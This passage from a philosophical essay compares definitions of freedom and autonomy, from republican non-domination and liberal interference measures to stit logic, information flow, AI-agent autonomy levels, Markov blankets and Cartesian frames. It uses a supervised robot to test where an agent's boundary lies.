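| Andrea, opening her drinks cupboard | unfree | not unfree | unfree |

In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to a cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob later refuses to hand it over, republicans do not call his refusal arbitrary, because Andrea controls it. The refusal also seems compatible with her self-government, since she is using Bob to carry out her own decision. Under independence, however, Bob counts as an obstacle like any other.

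The prisoner is harder to describe as governing himself. Pettit extends the idea from Andrea to citizens who jointly control their laws, and calls the prisoner "non-free" but not unfree. List and Valentini find this implausible. They want a definition of freedom to pick out every constraint that needs a justification, and to fit the ordinary use of the word. A prisoner can always demand a justification for his imprisonment, even if there is a good one, and people ordinarily call prisoners unfree. List and Valentini add that nearly every democratic decision goes against what some citizens say they want, so to call such decisions non-arbitrary, one must judge morally which interests deserve to count. A criterion of autonomy could avoid this moral judgment by exempting only interference that the agent personally controls, as Andrea does.

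### Does only the probability matter?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that liberals can count unused power as a limit on freedom. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) defines a person as unfree to do something if she could do it but for other people's actions or *dispositions* to act. Black's readiness to step in therefore makes Jones unfree to do otherwise, whether or not Jones tries.

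Kramer also measures a person's overall freedom by which *combinations* of actions she can perform, at once or in sequence. This explains how threats reduce freedom. If a neighbour credibly threatens to kill her for entering his garden, she is still free to enter it on Carter's definition, but she is not free to enter it and then go home.

To see how the probability of interference enters, suppose that on each of ten days a slave can stay on the estate or set out for town. Her master never minds if she stays. If she sets out, he stops her with probability $p$, independently each day. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible plans for the ten days, and a plan with $j$ trips succeeds with probability $(1-p)^j$. A simple measure of her freedom is the average over all plans:

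$$F(p)=\frac{1}{2^{10}}\sum_{j=0}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(1-p)^j=\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^{10}$$

| Probability $p$ that the master stops a trip | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom $F(p)$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

A slave's score is close to zero if her master would always stop her from going to town, even if she never tries to go and so is never stopped. If flattering him lowers $p$, it does so only for plans that include the flattery. Her other plans fail as often as before, so she is less free than one might infer from the lower $p$.

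However, as $p$ approaches 0, the slave's score approaches that of someone with no master. Republicans think this result is wrong. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, reply that only a very odd master would produce it. He would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave, or to die without arranging for her release, and yet refuse to free her now. In reality, domination makes interference more likely, and *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter as calling this a matter of empirical fact, other things being equal.

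The reply shows only that the two definitions usually agree, not that they measure the same thing. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) himself makes a similar distinction. Two definitions of freedom may give equivalent judgements because one phenomenon reduces to the other, or because two distinct phenomena tend to occur together.

Splitting $p$ into two factors makes the disagreement clearer. Let $t$ be the probability that the master tries to stop a trip and $s$ the probability that he succeeds if he tries, so that $p=ts$. A slave whose master rarely tries but always succeeds ($t=0.01$, $s=1$) has the same score of 0.95 as one whose master always tries but rarely succeeds ($t=1$, $s=0.01$). Only the first slave depends on her master's goodwill, because he could raise $t$ to 1 whenever he chose, while the second master already tries every time.

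A liberal can account for the chance that the master changes his mind, but that chance also depends on the master. Republicans therefore want to reduce $s$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their aim as making the master less of a master rather than improving his character.

### Anyone with a kitchen knife

If $s$ is what matters, many people have power over us. Carter and Shnayderman imagine Mark, whose wife could easily stab him as he falls asleep. She has no wish to, but the kindly master has no wish to interfere either. Strangers could push Mark under a train, and drivers could run him over at a crossing. Any of these people would probably succeed in ending everything he does if they tried. Carter and Shnayderman conclude that under List and Valentini's definition nobody is ever free to do anything.

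Republicans can partly defend their view because they count only power that someone can use with impunity, and Mark's wife would face punishment. List and Valentini cannot use this defence because they dropped the impunity condition along with the qualifier "arbitrary". They allow freedom to come in degrees, but Carter and Shnayderman reply that Mark is no better protected from his wife than the slave is from the master. Counting only permitted interference doesn't help either, because Mark's neighbour may lawfully mow the lawn and ruin his nap.

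Moen (2024) explains the difficulty more generally in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*. Protecting one person from interference means restraining others, with fences, guards or laws, and restraint is itself interference. A definition of freedom can count every kind of interference or require protection against interference, but if it does both, two people in the same society cannot both be free. Moen notes that Robinson Crusoe, on an island nobody can reach, would be completely protected.

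Giving Mark and the slave the same score is a more serious problem for a criterion of autonomy than giving only Crusoe a full score, which would matter little. Carter and Shnayderman make this objection using List and Valentini's own example of the US Patriot Act, which gave the government wide powers over residents. On the independence view, the act reduces the freedom of Joe, a Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, exactly as much as that of Musa, a Muslim student of nuclear physics from Pakistan. On the liberal measure, Musa loses more freedom because the government is far more likely to use its powers on him.

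Mark's situation does differ from the slave's in a way that bears on self-government. His wife could stop him with a knife, but she would struggle to use it to control what he does next week. She could threaten him into cooking dinner, but he could then leave, and the police would help him. The slave has nowhere to go, so her master can direct her day after day. $s$ measures only the power to stop an agent, which is different from the power to steer it.

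### Choices that cannot rule each other out

A branch of logic makes it possible to state this difference without any probabilities. Nuel Belnap, John Horty and others developed *stit* logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", to describe what agents bring about. At any moment there is a set of futures that are still possible. Each agent's available choices divide this set into non-overlapping groups, and an agent chooses by restricting the future to one group. The logic assumes *independence of agents*. If $K_i$ is any choice available to agent $i$ at that moment, then

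$$K_1\cap K_2\cap\dots\cap K_n\neq\varnothing$$

In other words, every combination of simultaneous choices is possible, so no agent's choice can rule out another's.

Masters and slaves satisfy this condition equally, so it does not guarantee freedom. Suppose a robot is waiting at a road, and its supervisor can brake or drive it remotely.

| | Supervisor does nothing | Supervisor brakes | Supervisor drives |
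|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries to cross | crosses | stays | crosses |
| Robot tries to stay | stays | stays | crosses |

All six combinations are possible, as independence requires. Because the supervisor can brake, the robot's choice has to be *trying* to cross rather than crossing. The supervisor can guarantee either outcome, crossing or staying, and the robot can guarantee neither. If the supervisor could brake the robot but not drive it, the robot could still guarantee that it stays.

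Independence implies that if a supervisor has a choice that guarantees an outcome, every choice open to the agent must be compatible with that outcome, so the agent cannot guarantee the opposite. This holds whether or not the supervisor ever uses the power, and however likely that is. The logic therefore accounts for control that a supervisor holds but does not use, although the independence condition alone does not rule out such control.

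The condition also applies only to choices made at the same moment. The logic allows the supervisor to remove the robot's wheels at nine o'clock and so leave it with fewer choices at ten.

Frankfurt's case also fits well with one version of the logic, in which an agent sees to it that something happens only if it might not have happened. Because Black would intervene if necessary, it is already certain that Jones will perform the action, so Jones does not see to it that he performs it. But he does see to it that he performs it without Black's help, which is very close to Frankfurt's own description.

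### Flow and capacity

Information theory distinguishes how much a supervisor influences an agent from how much it could. Let $U$ be the supervisor's signal and $A$ the agent's action. The flow is $I(U;A)$, calculated from how often the supervisor actually sends each signal. The capacity, which is the supervisor's empowerment over the agent, is the maximum of $I(U;A)$ over all the frequencies with which the supervisor could send the signals.

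Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cross, unless an order arrives. The supervisor sends an order at a fraction $p$ of the crossings, half of them "cross" and half "stay". The robot's action has 1 bit of entropy, and an observer who knows the signal is still uncertain whenever there was no order, so

$$I(U;A)=1-(1-p)=p \text{ bits}$$

The capacity is 1 bit for every $p$, even if the supervisor never sends an order, because it depends on what the supervisor could do, as the republican and independence definitions do. The flow instead depends on how often interference is likely, as Carter and Kramer's measure does.

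As with the perfectly predictable operator, a flow of zero does not even show that the supervisor has left the agent alone. If Black always wants the same thing, Jones's action never varies, so the flow is zero even if Black has to step in half the time.

Capacity has the opposite fault, because it does not distinguish orders from advice. A walker who would follow a friend's directions at a fork gives the friend 1 bit of capacity, even if she would ignore directions that led into a river. The robot's supervisor has the same capacity, but can determine what the robot does regardless of what it would otherwise have done. One must therefore check separately whether the influence would persist if the agent had reasons to resist it.

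### Definitions for software agents

Computer scientists have had to decide what to call autonomous in programs that nearly always have an owner. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, use three levels. An *object* has features and possible actions, an *agent* is an object with goals, and an *autonomous agent* also has motivations:

$$\text{motivations}\neq\varnothing$$

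A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, since it then serves that person's goal. Motivations, unlike goals, do not describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It usually decides to fit tyres to cars, but decides to recharge when its power is low and to pause when it is about to overheat.

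Under this definition, supplying an agent's goals counts against its autonomy, but blocking its actions does not. Whether a foreman presses the robot's stop button every hour or never presses it, the robot keeps its motivations and so remains autonomous. The definition also allows anyone to have designed those motivations, including this robot's motivation for "achievement", which means fitting tyres.

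Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as absolute, meaning that an agent either has it in every context or lacks it in every context. Cristiano Castelfranchi also connects autonomy with motivation, but he treats it as a relation. An agent is autonomous *from* a particular other agent *with respect to* a particular goal, action or resource, and it loses that autonomy if it depends on the other agent for that thing. The factory robot might be autonomous from the foreman in deciding when to recharge but not in gaining access to the cars. On this account, unused control does limit autonomy, because the slave of a kindly master depends on the master's permission to leave even if it is always given.

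Recent work on AI agents often defines autonomy by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. At its five levels, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. The level is a design decision and does not follow from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background.

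Because the levels describe an agent's design, some forms of control affect its level even if nobody uses them. An agent that needs approval still has to ask for it, even if the user approves every request and so never changes what the agent does. Similarly, a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause it and request changes, and this difference remains even if neither user ever intervenes. But the definition covers only involvement that is part of the agent's normal operation, so the calculator program counts as highly autonomous even though its user could delete it.

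*The Accountability Horizon*, whose social score appeared earlier, goes further in making autonomy relative to a human supervisor. Its score for independent belief is

$$\alpha^E=1-\frac{I(B_a;B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

where $B_a$ is what the agent believes and $B_h$ what the supervisor believes. The paper interprets a score of 0 to mean that human input fully determines the agent's beliefs. But an agent and a supervisor who each read the same thermometer also score 0, even if they have never communicated.

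The score for independent action is the probability that the agent takes an action the supervisor does not approve. An action counts as approved if the supervisor would choose it with a probability above $1/(2|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. With four actions, the threshold is 1/8. A supervisor who would choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 therefore approves the first three, and an agent that takes the fourth action 20% of the time scores 0.2.

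These two scores, and the one for how far the agent's objective diverges from the supervisor's, measure disagreement more than control. A slave who has come to want exactly what his master wants, and does only what his master approves of, scores 0 for action and objectives whether or not the master could stop him, while a rebellious slave scores high for belief and objectives even in chains. The profile reflects control, whether exercised or held in reserve, only where it changes how far the two parties agree.

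The paper's 2026 experiments used 3,000 synthetic groups of humans and agents, so they do not measure the autonomy of any deployed agent. Researchers could estimate $p$ from records of how often users interrupt deployed agents, but those records would not show how much control the users have but do not use.

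## Who decides where the agent ends?

Counting how often users interrupt an agent assumes that the users are outside it. Nobody would normally question that boundary, but if it were drawn to include the users, their interruptions could count as self-government rather than external control.

Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin, sets a switch to match and never touches the switch again. At every step, a robot copies the switch's position into its own state. If the operator and the switch belong to the environment, an observer who knows the switch's position can already predict the robot's next state, and the robot's present state adds nothing. The robot therefore scores 0 bits on $A_0$, which counts only what the present state adds to a prediction made from the environment. If the boundary also encloses the operator and the switch, nothing outside it helps predict the enlarged system's next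 state, but the system's present state predicts it perfectly. The enlarged system scores 1 bit, although the robot works exactly as before.

Experiments do not settle which boundary is right. If an experimenter changes only the robot's state, the robot goes back to copying the switch, and the interventional score $\hat{A}^*$ is 0. If the experimenter treats robot and switch as one system and sets both to 0 or both to 1, they stay there, and the score is 1 bit. $A^*$ is 1 bit for either boundary, but only because it counts the switch's steadiness as the robot's.

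### Four choices behind one verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a *reference frame*. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency*, which they divide into four, and argue that each one requires a choice:

- *Boundary.* Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a program that learns with a neural network, the agent might be the whole network or only its last few layers.
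- *Source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. Which system originates an action depends on the variables in the causal model.
- *Goal.* Almost any behaviour fits some goal, and a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, so observers need some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change of policy counts.

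One reply is that moving the boundary only changes which system is being scored. The robot and the robot with its operator are two systems with two scores, just as an empty cup and the same cup full of coffee have two weights, and nobody concludes from the cup that weight is relative. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that the other three choices remain. They are right about that, but their examples show only that more than one frame is possible. It doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary, as they also claim. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard, by which some frames would be better than others.

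### Growing the agent one variable at a time

Nobody would have to choose the agent's boundary if it followed from the system's dynamics. Krakauer and colleagues want a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect. The visitors record many variables over time, draw a provisional boundary and then enlarge it. If adding a variable raises the system's autonomy and reduces the flow of information from the environment, the variable probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy does not rise, they have included part of the environment needlessly.

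The table shows this procedure applied to the robot, first with an operator who tosses the coin once and then with one who tosses it again at every step.

| Operator | $A_0$ | $A^*$ | Flow from environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, operator outside | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One toss, operator inside | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New toss every step, operator outside | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New toss every step, operator inside | 1 | 1 | 0 |

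With a single toss, including the operator raises $A_0$ but not $A^*$. With a new toss at every step, both measures rise and the flow disappears, so the procedure makes the operator part of the individual. It does this because the operator controls the robot. Any method that groups variables by how well they predict one another is likely to group controllers with what they control.

Krakauer and colleagues also prove that neither autonomy measure can fall as the system grows. Adding a clock from the next room raises both by 1 bit, because the enlarged system's future includes the clock's future, which can be predicted from the clock alone. They expect that including a second animal's limbs would not improve predictions about the first animal. That is probably true, but the formulas also count predictions about the limbs. Requiring the flow to fall would exclude the clock, but also any part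 of the agent whose influence the other parts already predict.

### Entities that move

An agent may not be a fixed collection of variables. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A *glider* is a small pattern of several cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Within a few steps it occupies none of its original cells. If the grid had started differently, the glider might have gone elsewhere or never existed.

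A set of variables can allow for the glider's movement by including different cells at different times. But the set contains the same cells whether or not a glider passes through them, so it cannot represent a glider that might not have been there. Biehl therefore takes entities to be patterns, meaning particular values at particular places and times. To decide which patterns are entities, Biehl requires every part of a pattern to make the rest more probable:

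$$\iota(x)=\min_{\pi}\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)}>0$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of cutting the pattern $x$ into two or more parts $x_b$.

With the operator who tosses once, the pattern in which switch and robot both stay at 1 for several steps has probability 1/2, and so does every part of it. Cutting the pattern in two gives a ratio of $\tfrac12\div\tfrac14=2$, or 1 bit, and cutting it into more pieces gives a higher value, so $\iota$ is 1 bit. The robot's states alone also score 1 bit, as do the switch's. All three patterns are therefore entities, but the scores do not show which entity controls which.

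Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define actions for any chosen set of entities. An entity acts if a different entity could have occupied the same variables in the same environment and been different at the next step. For an agent with fixed variables, this is possible exactly when $H(S_{n+1}\mid E_n)>0$. The copying robot never acts by this definition, because the switch determines its next state. The robot and switch taken together do act, even if neither ever changes. We therefore have to choose the agent's boundary before we can apply the definition.

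Biehl and Virgo (2026) write in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* that there is still no widely accepted formal way to describe the organism-like structures in such grids. They let the observer choose where to look for patterns, which shapes to count and what changes the shapes can undergo. They then propose that each update of the grid should have only one shortest description in terms of those changes. Choosing moving gliders as the shapes satisfies this constraint, because two gliders never fit into the small region that a single glider could have come from. Choosing moving single cells does not, because a cell that is on usually has several neighbours it could have come from. The observer still chooses what to count, but the dynamics of the grid make some choices work better than others.

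### Where useful information crosses the boundary

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary that maximises semantic information, the information about the environment that a system needs to continue existing. This can give the opposite result to Krakauer and colleagues' procedure. Suppose the operator scraps disobedient robots. If the boundary excludes the operator, the robot needs 1 bit of information about its environment. If the boundary includes the operator, that bit is no longer about the environment, and the enlarged system scores 0 if it needs nothing else. This criterion therefore separates the robot from the operator, but it identifies the robot as an agent because the robot depends on its orders.

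The result also depends on size if one maximises the value of the information instead. The usual viability function is negative entropy, which adds up across independent systems. If a thousand birds live in separate forests and each remembers its own food stores, their information has a thousand times the value of one bird's. The best "agent" would then be all thousand birds together. Dividing by size might prevent this, but someone would have to decide how to measure size. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the search, and the choice of what to maximise, to future work.

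### Markov blankets

The best-known proposal looks for the boundary itself. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that makes inside and outside independent once an observer knows their values:

$$I(\text{inside};\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket})=0$$

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for statistical inference. In Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, anything that persists has a Markov blanket made of sensory and active states. Under further conditions, one can interpret the states inside the blanket as making inferences about the states outside.

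A boundary is not necessarily a Markov blanket, even if inside and outside interact only through it. Suppose a membrane generates a random bit at every step and passes it both inwards and outwards. One step later, inside and outside hold the same bit, while the membrane holds a new one. Given the membrane's present state, inside and outside still share 1 bit of information, so that state is not a blanket. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines the same difference between how parts are connected and which parts are statistically independent in systems out of equilibrium, which include all living things.

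Defenders reply that approximate blankets are common. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites proofs that, as systems gain variables, the probability of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1, if the blanket is allowed to leak a little. This supports the claim that agents have blankets, but it also implies that almost everything else has one. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hybrid Life* that without further constraints everything might count as a system, though they see an advantage in an approach that lets cells, people and societies all be agents at once.

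Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested for blankets in a simulated chemical mixture whose spots grow, divide, compete and die. Across 96,315 observations, the average concentration inside a spot shared about 0.11 bits of information with the concentration just outside. If the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge were a blanket, knowing the flow would have reduced the shared information to 0. Instead, the shared information rose to 0.19 bits, because the flow depends on both sides, so knowing the flow and the concentration on one side gives information about the other. Knowing the concentrations at the edge reduced the shared information only to 0.09 bits.

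A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as the spot's radius separated the spot almost completely from everything beyond it. But an even thinner band did the same for empty discs that Pearson placed between the spots, so this kind of blanket does not distinguish an organism from its surroundings. The test used averages at single moments, so a more detailed description might still reveal a thin blanket.

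Researchers also dispute what finding a blanket would prove. Raja and colleagues object that anyone can impose a blanket after the fact and redescribe the dynamics as inference. Bruineberg and colleagues accuse researchers in the field of confusing Pearl's statistical tool with a real boundary in the world. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that these are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and defends using blankets as helpful descriptions without claiming that they are real boundaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two readings. But if blankets are only helpful descriptions, they cannot show where an agent really ends.

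Even a perfect blanket would not show that an agent governs itself. Suppose the operator's switch signals the robot by radio. Once an observer knows the signal, the robot's state reveals nothing more about the switch. The signal is therefore a perfect blanket, even though the operator controls the robot through it.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* make the division into agent and environment an explicit mathematical choice. A frame consists of a set $A$ of ways the agent could be, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives the resulting world:

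$$A\times E\to W$$

One can write it as a table with a row for each element of $A$ and a column for each element of $E$. The agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has that property in every column, and *prevent* it if some row lacks it in every column. It *controls* a property that it can both ensure and prevent. For example, if either of two people can set off an alarm, each can ensure that it sounds, but neither can prevent it alone. If we treat the pair as a single agent, it can do both, so it controls whether the alarm sounds.

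If the robot alone is the agent, its table has one row, "copy the switch", and two columns, one for each position of the switch, so the robot controls nothing. If the agent also includes the operator, and a free choice replaces the coin toss, the rows and columns swap. The table then has two rows and one column, and the enlarged agent controls the robot's state.

Observing works much like knowledge in Garrabrant's earlier definition, with rows in place of policies. If the environment has at least one possible state, no agent can both observe and control the same property, for the same reason that an agent free to take either of two actions cannot know which it will take. The robot on its own trivially observes the position of the switch because it has only one row. The enlarged agent cannot observe the position because it controls it.

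Cartesian frames make it possible to calculate exactly how control changes when the boundary moves. But, like Garrabrant's definition of knowledge, they take the agent's options as given.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity is relative, but each frame of reference gives one right answer, and a rule converts it to any other frame. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the track. Some facts about the robot are also the same for every boundary. For example, flipping the switch changes the robot's state, but flipping the robot's state does not change the switch.

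People who think autonomy is relative to a frame can calculate a score for each boundary and explain why the scores differ. But if they also think the choice of frame is arbitrary, they have no answer to an operator who claims to be part of the robot and concludes that the robot governs itself. People who look for the boundary in the system's dynamics can reject some boundaries, but their methods give different answers about the operator's switch. A boundary around a well-coordinated whole may also enclose both a controller and the system it controls.

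The question being asked often determines where the agent ends. Anyone who asks whether the robot is independent of its operator is treating the operator as outside the agent. The 1 bit for the enlarged system is the correct answer to a different question, which is whether the robot and operator together depend on anything else.

This does not help when people disagree about what belongs to the agent. Suppose the guards got the hunger striker to decide to eat by implanting a device in his brain. If the device is part of him, the decision came from inside the boundary, and if it is not, something outside him changed his mind. His skin would enclose the device whether the guards had imposed it or he had chosen it himself. To decide whether the guards' device is part of him, we first need to know which motives are his own.
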